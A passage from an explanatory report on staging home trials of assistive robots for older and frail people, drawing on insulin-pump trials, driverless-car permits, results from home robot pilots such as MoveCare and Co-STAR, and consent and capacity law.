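Its designers limited the autonomy. Users could shift the glucose target only slightly, and the algorithm could not deliver more than a set maximum of insulin, whatever it had learned. Two children reached that maximum and still had high glucose, so they were prescribed additional insulin. When sensor data was missing, the pump continued with a background dose it had calculated earlier. A trial can therefore let a system learn continuously while limiting what it can do, and those limits are easier to check than the learning itself. Developers can also slow the learning. Kovatchev describes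 an earlier 12-week trial in which an algorithm revised each participant's settings once a week, which leaves time for someone to review a change before it has run for long.

The adverse event counts for the two groups in the bionic pancreas trial are hard to compare. The researchers recorded 244 events in the bionic pancreas group and only 10 in the comparison group. Most were episodes of high glucose, and the medical monitor attributed nearly all of those to failed infusion sets. But the protocol required reports of such failures only from the bionic pancreas group, which also received ketone meters and instructions to tell staff about problems. Glucose sensors worn by both groups showed fewer long periods of high glucose with the bionic pancreas. A home robot trial that changes its reporting rules between stages will have the same problem, and its team could conclude that a safer stage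 was more dangerous.

Researchers testing automated insulin delivery could withdraw supervision and still see what happened, because the glucose sensor records the main outcome every few minutes. Few care robots have this advantage. A robot that prompts someone to drink water, for example, has no comparable record of whether the person is hydrated or stumbled on the way to the kitchen.

### Driverless car permits in California and the United Kingdom

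California requires companies to reduce supervision of driverless cars in a fixed order, with a permit for each stage. A company first tests with a safety driver in the vehicle, then without one, and can apply to deploy vehicles commercially only after both stages. To carry paying passengers, it also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced the state's current autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must complete 50,000 miles in each of the two testing phases for light vehicles, or 500,000 in each for heavy ones, as Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. At least 200,000 of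 the million miles for a heavy vehicle must be in California, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

Numerical thresholds like these are rare in home robotics, but they measure how much testing a company has done, not how well it went. American drivers cover around 80 million miles for each death on the road, so 100,000 miles without one is almost no evidence about fatal crashes. Most of that evidence has to come from the safety case. The mileage requirement does ensure that a company spends a reasonable time finding ordinary faults before it removes the driver.

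Home robot trials could set a minimum number of hours, similar to the 50,000-mile minimum for driving. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 50,000 miles takes 2,500 hours, which a hundred robots each working an hour a day would reach in 25 days. Only hours worked near a participant should count, and some would have to be in the conditions of the next stage, such as a home with no carer present.

A California permit is also tied to what the company said it would do. Covington explains that the company needs a permit modification before it makes certain listed changes. The department can revoke a permit if the vehicles pose an "unreasonable risk", but the regulations don't define the phrase, so the criteria for revoking a permit are much less clear than those for moving to the next stage.

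The United Kingdom relies more on time limits. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers can grant permits for automated passenger services, and the regulations for the scheme went before Parliament in April 2026. Permits can last up to five years, but the first pilots will get only about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*. The operator must then apply for renewal, even if it has driven very few miles. The early permits may not be for a cautious stage, however. *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, Alexander's July 2025 statement to Parliament as transport secretary, described pilots with paying passengers and no safety driver from spring 2026.

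A service that resembles a taxi or private hire car also needs consent from every taxi licensing authority in its area, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026).

Under section 87(3) of the Act, which the Department for Transport quoted in its consultation, the minister must consider whether, and to what extent, a permit is likely to improve understanding of how to design and provide automated passenger services for older and disabled people. The Act also requires operators to publish reports that cover the steps they have taken to meet these passengers' needs. In 2026, the department's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme government response* announced an Accessibility Advisory Panel.

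The minister only has to consider what people could learn about vulnerable users from a pilot, and can still permit one that will carry hardly any disabled passengers. Still, the provision makes such learning a reason to approve a trial, whereas Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires only that vulnerable users be protected. If an ethics board applied the same test to home robots, a company that had recruited healthy 65-year-olds because they were easier would have to explain what people could learn from the trial about frail 85-year-olds.

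### Four steps for aged-care robots

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues propose a sequence designed for robots and sensors in aged care, with steps for simulation, laboratory trials, pilot studies and long-term use. The limits in the right-hand column come partly from their discussion and partly from the size and length of each kind of study.

| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
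| Simulation and recorded data | How the system copes with clutter, blocked views and poor light, and how fast it recovers after losing its position | Reliability in real homes, especially as the data contains few older voices and many staged falls |
| Laboratory | Whether the emergency stop works, how close the robot comes to people, and whether the consent process is practical | How people treat the robot after a month, or what happens when the furniture moves |
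| Pilot, over weeks or months | Fit with daily routines, false alarms, early acceptance and early signs of benefit | Rare harms, or whether use will last once the novelty has gone |
| Long-term use | Maintenance needs, lasting use and effects on carers' workload, with randomised trials where possible | Safety for people the study excluded, or for later versions of the software |

The steps follow a similar order to the insulin sequence, but the simulation step is weaker. The diabetes simulator modelled one bodily system that researchers had studied for decades, whereas a home simulator must represent rooms, objects and an old person's behaviour. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues therefore treat simulation results as necessary for moving to the laboratory but not as proof of reliability. They also recommend using a core set of measures, such as near misses and false alarms, at every step,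 which would avoid the reporting problem in the bionic pancreas trial.

The proposal sets no numerical thresholds for moving from one step to the next, such as a minimum number of homes or hours or a maximum number of false alarms. The closest it comes is an observation that effective projects expand "once routines are stable", but it does not define "stable". This is understandable, because no single set of thresholds could suit everything the proposal covers, from talking companions to robots that hand people objects. But a team that adopts the four steps without adding its own thresholds can move on whenever it feels ready.

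The thresholds for a reminder robot might be 200 successful emergency stops in the laboratory, then three months in which staff cleared every blocked doorway within 15 minutes and no participant had more than one false alarm a week. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also suggest that developers publish "adaptation budgets", which would be written limits on learning, much like the bionic pancreas's maximum dose.

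### Whether success with fit people predicts safety for frail people

Most staged trials start with people who are relatively fit and well supervised, but the final product is for people who may be less fit and less closely supervised. If results from the first group don't carry over to the second, passing the early stages could create unjustified confidence in the system.

The insulin trials support some optimism about older users, since people over 60 gained only slightly less than younger participants. EMJ's *Automated Insulin Systems Safe and Effective for Older Adults* reports that AIDE-T1D included people up to 86 and that those with mild cognitive impairment managed the devices as well as the others, although older participants took longer to train than younger ones. Galeano and colleagues describe records from 8,542 users aged 65 or over, whose average time in range was above 78%,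 with similar results among those over 75. But these are people whose doctors prescribed a pump and who kept using it, so the records include few people for whom a pump would not have worked.

There is much less evidence on frail users. *Closed-loop systems*, a review of these technologies, identifies the lack of frail participants with significant cognitive impairment as an important limitation of the trials in people over 60. *Ageing well with diabetes* finds very little data on pump users with complex medical conditions or physical and cognitive impairments. There is reason to expect different results in frail people, because they may eat irregularly or lose muscle, both of which make their insulin needs harder to predict, and because most current systems still depend on the user to enter meals.

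The same result can also pass a gate set for fit people but fail one set for frail people. Guidelines that Galeano and colleagues cite recommend less than 4% of time below 70 mg/dL for most adults, but less than 1% for older people in poor health. The 1.58% in AIDE-T1D meets the first target but not the second, and a team that reused the thresholds from its earlier gates would not notice the failure.

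Living alone makes the comparison even less reliable. A severe low by definition requires another person's help, so everyone in a trial can recover because somebody was there to give them sugar. A person alone in a flat could die from the same low. Carers affect the results of robot trials in the same way when they move a rug before the robot reaches it or repeat a reminder that the participant didn't hear. An early stage provides better evidence about unsupervised use if the team records every such intervention and works out what would probably have happened without it.

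Participants' medical histories also affect a trial's results. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* followed people using Loop, an open-source insulin system, in their ordinary lives. They had 51 episodes of severe low blood sugar in six months, only one of which the researchers attributed to Loop. The rate was substantially higher among people who had had an episode in the three months before the study. A trial that excludes people with recent problems, as a cautious first stage might, will therefore record a lower rate than the wider population will experience later, even if the system works equally well for both groups.

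One reply is that frail people can enter early, with fewer tasks, shorter periods and more supervision than fit participants have at the same time. A Cambridge group did something close to this with a fully automated insulin system for type 2 diabetes. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes the group's first trial, in which 26 adults on dialysis, with a mean age of 68, used the system for 20 days. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time, compared with 37.7% on their usual treatment, and it was low for slightly less of the time. The group then ran an eight-week trial with 28 adults whose mean age was 59.

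The frailer group had a lot to gain, which is a reason not to make such people wait. In another trial that Galeano and colleagues review, 72 adults at high risk of low blood glucose spent 3.7 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL with automation. A trial that admitted only people with few lows would probably not have shown such a clear benefit.

Enrolling frail people early exposes those whom a failure would hurt most to the least tested version of a system. It also makes harm from the system hard to identify, because frail people are so often ill. Participants in the dialysis trial had six serious adverse events besides an episode of severe low blood sugar. One was a fatal bowel obstruction that occurred before treatment began or between the two treatments. The investigators judged none of the six related to the study. In a robot trial with similar participants and no comparison group,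 one extra fall would be very weak evidence that the robot had caused harm.

Letting frail people join early under tight limits seems better than leaving them until last, provided that they have their own criteria for moving to the next stage. Fit participants might spend afternoons alone with a robot while frail participants use it only with a carer in the next room. The frail group would use the robot alone only after building up enough supervised hours, and good results from the fit group would not count towards those hours. The criteria also need to cover periods when the system isn't working. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy* reports that the one severe episode of low blood glucose in the automated part of the dialysis trial occurred after the system had been off for at least 24 hours.

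## What trials of assistive robots in homes have found

Studies of assistive robots in private homes are much smaller than the insulin trials, and most are shorter. They provide good evidence on how the robots fail there and who stops using them. They contain very little about injuries, partly because few researchers report having looked for any.

### Early robots and the MoveCare project

Hobbit, a one-armed robot on wheels, could pick objects up from the floor, respond to emergencies and offer entertainment, fitness exercises and communication. It spent three weeks at a time in homes in three European countries. According to *User Experience Results of Setting Free a Service Robot for Older Adults*, users chose what to do with it instead of following a schedule of tasks, which revealed problems that set tasks would have missed. The team's main results cover 16 older adults, although Luperto,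 Romeo and colleagues (2022), in *User feedback and remote supervision for assisted living with mobile robots*, count 18 users.

A comparison of home robot projects suggests that researchers traded trial length against robot autonomy. The CompanionAble robot drove itself but stayed only two days with each of its 15 users. GiraffPlus kept robots in 15 homes for up to a year, but a person drove them remotely. EnrichMe tested an autonomous robot for ten weeks in about ten homes, although the robot waited for someone to press a button.

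*Integrating Social Assistive Robots, IoT, Virtual Communities and Smart Objects* (Luperto, Monroy and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial by MoveCare, an EU-funded project, with 25 people in Spain and Italy, all over 65 and living alone. One dropped out. The others used a system of room sensors, tablet activities and gadgets, such as a ball that measures grip strength, for at least ten weeks each. Thirteen of them also had Giraff-X, a wheeled robot that came to find them, reminded them to weigh themselves and asked questions to test their memory. In an emergency, a carer could drive the robot remotely and talk to the person through it. The project collected data from more than 300 weeks of use.

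People with the robot used the rest of the equipment more. Several people without it tried the system for a few days and then gave up. But the robot made the system harder to use. The median score on a standard usability questionnaire was 57.5 with the robot and 72.5 without, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 68 is the usual pass mark.

The team did not assign people to the two groups at random, which weakens this comparison. Some people in the group without robots had agreed to take part only if they didn't get one, and others were there because there were too few robots. Someone who refuses a robot may well be less keen on a smart ball too, and Luperto, Monroy and colleagues acknowledge that the robot group may simply have been more engaged.

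Usability scores were also lower among older participants and those who did worse on a short test of cognition. None of the four participants who lived in an assisted-living building, whose average age was nearly 85, gave the system a passing score. The team excluded these four from some analyses as outliers, along with a person whose internet connection kept failing. Excluding the four makes sense for testing whether the system suits healthy people in their seventies, but an 85-year-old who needs some help is closer to the eventual customer, so these four may be the most informative people in the study.

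### What went wrong in ten flats

Luperto, Romeo and colleagues published unusually detailed fault records for ten of the MoveCare robots. Over 132 weeks, these robots covered nearly 14 km without hitting anyone or damaging any furniture. They lost track of their position 455 times and often had to ask the user for help.

Over the 132 weeks, the robots spent about 98% of the time standing at their chargers and only 488 hours moving. A robot can only run into someone while it is moving, so the trial period is much weaker evidence about collisions than its length suggests. The robots got lost about once per hour of movement.

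The success rate also depends on the denominator. The robots succeeded in 86% of the reminders, questions and weighing requests that reached an outcome. But 232 of the 1,539 planned requests never did, for reasons such as a lost internet connection or an empty flat, so the robots completed only 73% of the planned total. The system rescheduled the missed requests for later days, which is fine for a weigh-in but would not be for heart medication.

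These figures also leave out four of the 14 people who received a robot:

- One dropped out because a poor internet connection made the system unreliable.
- Another had similar problems and carried on, but with a robot that could not move for almost the whole pilot.
- A 92-year-old kept the system switched off throughout.
- The managers of the assisted-living building turned one robot off when the COVID-19 lockdown began.

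Three robots broke down. The team took about two weeks to replace each one and did not count that time. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of how a working robot behaves, but would be misleading in a study of whether people can rely on one.

The most serious failure happened at midnight in the flat of a 75-year-old man. A microphone wrongly registered a sound as a call for help, and the robot spent half an hour looking for him while he slept behind a closed bedroom door. It then got stuck behind a half-closed door and asked for help aloud, which woke him. He cancelled the alarm and went back to bed. Two hours later, the robot woke him again with its battery nearly empty, and he got up and took it back to its charger.

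In one pilot, a 75-year-old man had to get up twice in the night to deal with a robot, a near miss in which nobody was hurt. Luperto, Romeo and colleagues call it a critical failure, but Luperto, Monroy and colleagues write of the same pilot that "No incident or major failure occurred". This disagreement shows why a team should define an incident before a trial starts.

Laboratory testing had missed the problem. The engineers had tested the robot's response to a false alarm, to a user it could not reach and to night-time, but only separately. Long home trials are useful largely because they produce combinations of conditions that nobody thought to test.

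### Robot-led therapy at home

Cognitive stimulation therapy uses structured conversation and puzzles to exercise the memory and language of people with dementia. Family carers can lead it, but many lack the time. In their Co-STAR study, Akinrintoyo and Salomons put a small robot and a tablet in nine homes for a week each. Participants pressed a button on the tablet, and the robot led a half-hour activity such as recognising landmarks or completing proverbs. All nine participants had the capacity to consent.

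The researchers asked for a session every day, or 63 in total, and participants completed 31. The number per person ranged from none to eight. Even this slightly flatters the robot, because one enthusiastic man did three sessions on his first day. People used the robot on 26 of the 63 days, and the researchers recorded the reasons for the other 37:

| Reason for a missed session | Sessions |
|---|---|
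| No carer available | 10 |
| Technical failure, such as lost power or internet | 8 |
| Loss of interest | 7 |
| Difficulty with the tablet | 6 |
| Other commitments | 6 |

The robot worked autonomously, but many of its users could not start it or continue using it without help. The researchers reported that a carer was present at 16 of the 31 sessions. A man of 98 who lived alone completed no sessions because his children visited only occasionally. A woman of 94, also living alone, completed five, all with her daughter operating the system. One woman could not swipe to unlock the tablet. The robot was meant to save carers' time but still depended on it, and a large physical start button would have helped more than a better therapy program.

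Six of the nine people managed at least two sessions in the week, compared with 40% of pairs in an earlier trial of carer-led therapy. Akinrintoyo and Salomons treat this as evidence for the robot. But their figure covers a single week in which the robot was new, so it probably overstates what people would keep up for months. The usability score of 81 out of 100 may also be too high, because it comes from six participants and leaves out three who had completed only four sessions between them.

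Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, ran a longer study with four university students aged 23 to 27 who had raised anxiety. None was elderly or disabled. For six weeks, a soft crocheted robot called Blossom and a website guided them through four therapy exercises a week. All four finished, but they had been offered a $250 gift card for doing so.

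All four homes also had technical faults. The robot failed to connect or switch on, its speech broke off, and the website lost answers or marked finished exercises as incomplete. These problems had not stood out when the team earlier tested the system on 103 students in a laboratory, where the main technical complaint was that the robot and the website sometimes fell out of sync. Many people with dementia, unlike the students, could not restart the robot or retype a lost answer.

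### A four-legged robot at home

In *Beyond Cybathlon*, Scheidemann, Cramariuc and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich brought a four-legged robot with an arm to the home of Samuel Kunz, who uses a motorised wheelchair and has limited use of his hands. Kunz told the robot what he wanted, and a language model matched his request to an object on a map of the home. The robot walked to the object by itself, and Kunz then steered its arm with a mouth-operated joystick. He could cancel whatever the robot was doing by pressing a button with his chin.

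Kunz attempted each of seven tasks three times. Five of the tasks, such as fetching a drink or heating a meal, combined autonomous walking with manual control, and he succeeded in 13 of those 15 runs. One run failed because the speech software misrecognized what he said and the robot walked to the wrong object. The other failed because the software miscalculated where the robot should go. Kunz chose the remaining two tasks himself, pouring a glass of water and plugging in his wheelchair, and completed all six runs using only manual control.

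He found the tasks with autonomous walking less mentally demanding. The team's conclusion that autonomy reduced the effort is plausible, but the two manual tasks also needed more dexterity, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of autonomy.

The successful runs total about 35 minutes. Kunz had also trained with the system for roughly 40 hours to compete in a race for assistive robots, and had helped refine its controls. The study is good evidence that an expert can do useful things with such a robot while its engineers are nearby, but it provides very little evidence about how a new user would manage alone at home with a heavy walking robot.

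### Longer studies in New Hampshire and Hangzhou

According to Sanborn, one of the five families in the New Hampshire pilot had finished by November 2025, and the team expected the rest to finish early in 2026. UNH (2026) announced in September that the robot had completed a series of home tests and that participants had praised its reliability and its effect on carers' stress. The announcement gives no figures for prompts, faults, falls or withdrawals, so outsiders can't yet check whether the praise is justified.

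One man came to find the robot's shoe reminder intrusive. This is probably the most useful published finding so far, because the reminder might have looked like a success in a one-week study. UNH says the robot "ensures that care recipients comply" with its prompts. That may be right for some medicines, but a man who already resents a reminder about shoes will resent a robot that insists. The team needs to decide which prompts a person may ignore.

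Sanborn reported that the planned randomised trial would replace the pilot's tailored services with standard protocols. This would make it easier to say what the trial tested, but it would also remove some of the tailoring that may have made the pilot work. One solution would be to offer every pair the same menu of services, let them switch items off, and record each choice.

Zhejiang Online's *潮声丨和机器人做三年“室友”* (2026) reports on a much larger and longer project in China, which will give companion robots to 300 to 500 households and track the households for three years. Zhou Chaonan, who chairs the company Runze Group, leads it jointly with Su Jun of Tsinghua University. The first 30 households, in Hangzhou, took robots home in early August 2026. Most consist of older people who live alone or whose children have moved out. One robot plays board games with a small mechanical arm, and another,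 shaped like a little dog, chats, tells stories and answers questions.

After a month, participants could start the robots without help. But one woman had to lean in to hear the talking robot, and it often misunderstood people with regional accents. Participants used it less after it gave a few irrelevant answers. The board-game robot has a louder voice and a narrower task, and participants in many homes used it noticeably more.

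The researchers plan to visit every two months. To protect privacy, the talking robot records no video and saves only how often people use it, not full conversations. So if it gave someone bad advice about a medicine, the researchers would probably learn of it only if that person remembered and mentioned it weeks later.

### How the studies compare

| Study | Participants and length | Autonomy and supervision | Failures and drop-outs | Adverse events, stopping rule or independent monitor |
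|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveCare | 24 people, 13 with a robot, at least 10 weeks | Autonomous, with remote technicians | One drop-out, three robots replaced, 455 position losses in ten homes | "No incident" and no collisions; stopping rule and monitor not reported |
| Co-STAR | 9 people with dementia, 1 week | Autonomous once started; carer at about half of sessions | No session on 37 of 63 days; two people lost interest and one never began | Not reported |
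| ETH Zurich robot | 1 trained user, 21 task runs | Robot walks by itself, user steers the arm, researchers nearby | Two failed runs | Not reported |
| Blossom exercises | 4 students, 6 weeks | Automated exercises, with remote support | Faults for all four, no drop-outs | Home results list faults but no harms; suicide risk screened before entry |
| New Hampshire pilot | 5 families, about 6 months | Autonomous, maintained by graduate students | Not reported | Not reported |
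| Hangzhou | 30 households so far, 3 years planned | Companion robots, visits every two months | Low volume and misheard accents; drop-outs not reported | Not reported |

"Not reported" may mean that nothing happened, that something happened and the researchers left it out, or that nobody asked. The last two columns for New Hampshire and Hangzhou come from news accounts, and fuller papers may fill them in.

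MoveCare's "no incident" most likely means that the team blamed no incident on the system. Adverse events also include harms that the system did not cause, and between a quarter and a third of people over 65 fall each year. MoveCare's 300 weeks amount to nearly six years for one person, so one or two falls would have been normal, as would some illness. By contrast, the investigators in the dialysis trial of automated insulin also listed serious adverse events that they judged unrelated to the study. Such a list looks worse but is far more useful, because readers can question the judgement about causes.

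Luperto, Monroy and colleagues also report that no participant needed emergency help during the pilot. Some people called the robot to try it out or for fun, and most said it made them feel safer. Their confidence may be justified, but it came from drills and false alarms. The pilot never tested whether the robot could reach someone who had fallen, and the robots could not have reached anyone in a bathroom because they were not allowed to enter one.

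### What small samples can show

Nine homes are enough to find common problems. If a fault affects one home in four, the chance that it appears at least once among nine homes is about 92%. This is why Co-STAR could show in a week that lost internet connections and the lack of a carer stop people from using a therapy robot. A team can then fix such problems before starting a larger trial.

A trial in the same nine homes would have only about a 4% chance of detecting an injury that affects one home in 200, and ruling out harms that rare takes far more exposure than any of these studies has. A small study can still provide some information about rare injuries by recording near misses, as Luperto, Romeo and colleagues did with the midnight alarm, but it can't reliably estimate how often the injuries occur.

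Small samples are also weak evidence of benefit, particularly without a comparison group. Dementia usually gets worse over six months, so a robot could be helping a person whose condition declines throughout the study. A person could also improve for reasons unrelated to the robot. Randomised trials can deal with this, and they are feasible. Akinrintoyo and Salomons describe one of 46 older adults with mild cognitive impairment, in which four weeks of daily hour-long sessions with a home-care robot improved working memory and reduced anxiety. The trial planned in New Hampshire, with 60 pairs, could reasonably show whether a robot reduces carers' stress, but probably not whether it prevents broken hips.

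### Novelty, willing households and repairs

Users may lose interest in a robot once it is no longer new. Two of the nine Co-STAR participants had lost interest within the week. Zhejiang Online reported that a Hangzhou welfare centre brought in care robots about ten years ago. Residents enjoyed them at first but tired of the repetitive conversation and awkward controls, and the robots were sitting unused in less than two years. Researchers running a three-month trial there might have concluded that the robots were a success.

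Novelty can also affect safety, because people watch a new machine closely. After the midnight alarm, the same man supervised his robot so carefully that he stood in its path and kept it from returning to its charger. Someone who has lived with a robot for a year is less likely to watch it, so an early record without accidents may be partly due to vigilance that later fades. Loss of interest can also make a robot look safer than it is, because a robot that nobody uses has few chances to hurt anyone. Researchers can check for both effects by reporting use and near misses month by month instead of as one total.

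The households were also unusually suitable. MoveCare accepted only people who were keen on technology, had fast internet and scored well on the cognition test, and whose homes had no pets, stairs or rugs. These limits were sensible for a first stage, but wheeled robots will later have to work in homes with rugs and pets. In New Hampshire, Brenda Marquis had written to a robotics professor to ask about robot dogs before she and her husband got their robot, according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026). In Hangzhou, community workers went door to door asking older residents what they needed and whether they would accept a robot. This approach may reach people who would never contact a professor, but the robots still went only to residents who were willing to have one.

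Researchers should not force a robot on an unwilling household to get a better sample, but they can record how many people they approached, how many refused and why, and how many homes they rejected. If 190 of 200 households refused because of the cameras, that would be an important result, even if the other ten loved the robot.

The researchers kept repairing and changing the systems. MoveCare's technicians could log in to the robots remotely and replay the events before a fault. After the midnight alarm, the team stopped the robots from moving at night except in an emergency. The team also dropped random memory questions, such as what the person in the next seat on the bus had been wearing, after users rang to say that the robot "had gone insane". The median usability score was 47.5 among people who took part only in the first round and 65 among those who joined for the second.

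The team was right to make these changes, since leaving a known fault in someone's home to keep the data consistent would be hard to defend. But the results therefore reflect several versions of the robot and the help of a skilled support team. In MoveCare, each country had a clinician and a technician on call, backed by university engineers, for a fleet of just over a dozen robots. A company with thousands of customers would be unlikely to match that level of support.

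The trial team can allow for this by logging every repair, remote login and home visit, and by reporting results separately for each version. Before deciding whether to expand use widely, the team could also run a stage with only the support that ordinary customers would get. This could reveal problems, such as robots getting stuck behind doors for days, while only ten homes are affected.

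## Consent when participants depend on care or may lack capacity

Most participants in home studies so far could decide for themselves whether to take part. Many people who will eventually use care robots can't, and others can but would find it hard to refuse the relative or nurse who helps them wash and eat.

People with capacity can still join a trial they don't want or don't fully understand. For the Co-STAR trial of robot-led therapy, Akinrintoyo and Salomons worked with care managers at memory clinics and independent living centres to recruit nine people with dementia who had enough capacity to consent. If a participant's carer was their spouse or partner, the carer's consent supported the participant's own. Four of the nine joined mainly because their families wanted them to. One woman's partner called himself "the driving force behind trying it" and said she wouldn't have done it on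 her own. She withdrew over privacy concerns. Another woman was keen to take part but had assumed she could keep the robot for a month, although the trial lasted a week.

### Explaining the trial and checking understanding

The EU's rules for medical device trials are a good model, even for robots that aren't medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, requires a qualified member of the research team to interview each participant beforehand and explain the trial's risks, benefits, length and alternatives. The team must check that participants have understood and give them enough time to decide. A person who cannot write can consent in another way in front of an impartial witness.

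It helps to bring the home robot to the consent discussion. The researcher can drive it down the hall, have it speak at its usual volume, and show on a screen what its camera picks up through an open bathroom door. She should also explain what the robot will not do, because a participant who assumes it will call an ambulance might stop wearing an alarm pendant.

It is better to ask participants to explain the trial in their own words, and then to stop the robot and cover its camera themselves, than to ask "Do you understand?" Most people say yes to that question, so the answer proves little. A participant who can describe the stop button but can't find it has understood the information sheet but still can't protect himself.

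Who asks for consent also matters. Under the *National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research* (2025) from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), which took effect on 23 June 2026, researchers should consider whether the person asking is someone the participant relies on for care. They should also consider whether anyone with power over the participant would gain if the participant agreed. A daughter who could go back to work if a robot watched her father would clearly gain. The researcher should therefore offer to speak to him alone for a few minutes and tell him that his care won't change if he refuses.

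Excluding families altogether would be a mistake. One Co-STAR participant, aged 94, was nervous about the robot and talked it over with her daughter, who promised to do the sessions with her. The daughter later reported that her mother "lost the fear factor". To an outsider, such encouragement can look much like pressure, so a researcher can ask the mother what she would do if her daughter had no preference.

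### Assessing capacity

In England and Wales, researchers must presume that an adult has capacity and help them to decide before concluding otherwise, according to *Mental Capacity Act*, guidance from England's Health Research Authority (HRA). A person lacks capacity only if an impairment of the mind or brain prevents them from making the decision. Making an unwise choice is not enough to show that they lack capacity. The researcher is responsible for the judgement and consults care professionals where appropriate.

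The test for capacity concerns one decision at a time, so a participant might be able to consent to a robot that plays music but not to one that a stranger can steer from another country.

Researchers often start with a short screening test, such as the University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent (UBACC). It has ten questions about the trial, including what it is for and whether the person has to take part. Each answer scores from zero to two, and the test usually takes less than five minutes. Dilip Jeste and colleagues tested it in 2007 on 127 outpatients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 30 healthy people, using an imaginary drug trial. It identified most of the people whose capacity was in doubt, but it also flagged some who could decide. A low score should therefore lead to a better explanation or a fuller assessment, not to automatic exclusion.

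The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR) is a 15- to 20-minute structured interview. It gives separate scores for understanding the trial, appreciating how it applies to oneself, reasoning about it and expressing a choice, but has no overall pass mark. Scott Kim and colleagues used it in 2001 with 37 people who had mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. The patients scored well below healthy older people, but experts judged that a substantial minority could still consent.

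Expert judgement is itself an imperfect standard. In 1997, Daniel Marson and colleagues showed five doctors the same recorded interviews with people who had mild Alzheimer's disease. The doctors agreed only 56% of the time on whether a patient could consent to treatment.

A team might combine the two instruments by giving everyone the short test and interviewing only the people it flags. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 people with early dementia volunteer and ten of them lack capacity for this decision. The short test catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags six of the other 30. The team then gives 15 people the long interview, which takes five hours instead of more than 13 for everyone. It also enrols the one person the test missed, who can't consent, which is a reason to keep checking capacity after the trial begins.

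Both instruments depend on questions that researchers write for each trial. Much of the evidence about the instruments comes from drug trials, where the treatment stays the same. For a home robot, the questions should cover what a remote operator can see, how to make the robot leave, and whether its behaviour might change.

### Recording the choice and noticing a change of mind

The consent record should include the date, who was present, and the software version and operating limits that the participant agreed to. Under the NHMRC statement, researchers should discuss in advance the possibility that a participant's capacity will fluctuate or disappear, and the consent meeting is a good time to do this. For example, a researcher might ask a man whether the robot should stay if he no longer knows what it is for.

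Dissent is a refusal shown by words or behaviour, including by a person who cannot give legal consent. In a home, it might mean turning the robot to face the wall, leaving the room when it arrives, or unplugging it. But people may also unplug a system for other reasons. One Co-STAR participant unplugged his and missed two days of sessions, yet he was the trial's keenest user. The 92-year-old in the MoveCare trial who kept the system switched off throughout seems much more likely to have been refusing.

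When a participant seems to object to the robot, the team should stop it first and find out the reason afterwards. Often no researcher is there, so the robot needs to treat a push or "go away" as an instruction to leave, and to log it for someone to review soon afterwards. The log won't show that a participant now spends her afternoons in the bedroom to avoid the robot, but her carers might notice if the team asks them about changes in her routine.

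Under HRA guidance, researchers can generally assume that a participant who consented still has capacity, as long as the researchers watch for signs of change. That is probably not enough for a long dementia trial. Under English law, a person who can retain information only briefly may still have capacity, but a man who forgets by morning why there is a robot in his kitchen needs frequent explanations. For other participants, a five-minute conversation each month would add only half an hour over six months. The team should also repeat the conversation after a hospital stay and before each gate.

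### Who decides when a participant cannot

A representative is a person legally entitled to decide about research for someone who lacks capacity. The table compares the EU's device rules, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* in England and Wales, the US Common Rule and Australia's national statement.

| | Who decides | Main conditions | If the person objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU device trials | A representative whom national law empowers | Direct benefit that outweighs the risks; a link to the person's condition; no comparable data available from people who can consent | The investigator must respect an explicit refusal by someone able to form an opinion and assess the information |
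| England and Wales | The researcher, after consulting someone close to the person or an independent person | A link to the impairing condition; no equally effective study possible with only people who have capacity; a proportionate possible benefit, or useful knowledge at negligible risk | The researcher must stop anything the person appears to resist, unless it protects them from harm or discomfort |
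| United States | A representative under state law or, if no law covers the point, under the institution's policy | The ethics board's usual tests, plus extra safeguards | No specific federal rule for adults, but boards can set one |
| Australia | A guardian or other person authorised by state or territory law | Respect for earlier wishes; ethics review matched to the level of risk | Researchers must consider pausing and looking for the cause; a sustained, clear refusal is binding |

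Suppose a woman with moderate dementia can't follow the explanation of a trial, and her son wants her to try a robot that detects when she gets out of bed at night. In an EU device trial, being her son may not give him the authority to consent for her. According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2021), national law determines who can represent her. Article 64 of the device rules also requires scientific grounds to expect that taking part will benefit her directly. This would probably exclude her from an early stage meant mainly to find faults. Nobody may offer her or her son an incentive beyond expenses and lost earnings, so promising that she can keep the robot might be unlawful.

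If a woman lacks the capacity to consent to a home trial, nobody in England and Wales can consent for her. The researcher would ask a "consultee", such as her son, what she would probably have wanted. If he thinks she would have refused, the researcher must leave her out. If he thinks she would have agreed, the researcher still makes the decision and is responsible for it. A trial that wouldn't benefit her can be justified if it has negligible risk and would produce useful knowledge, but not if it significantly interferes with her privacy. A camera in her bedroom probably would, so the team would have to show that she herself might benefit.

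In England, university ethics committees can't approve this kind of research, according to the HRA, and the rules cover interviews and observation as well as physical procedures. The research must also be connected with an impairing condition, so a general trial of a laundry-folding robot could not include this woman, however useful she might find the robot.

In the United States, the son's authority would depend on the state and perhaps on the university. Federal rules set detailed limits on research with children but have no equivalent for adults who lack capacity, so two ethics boards could reach different decisions about the same plan.

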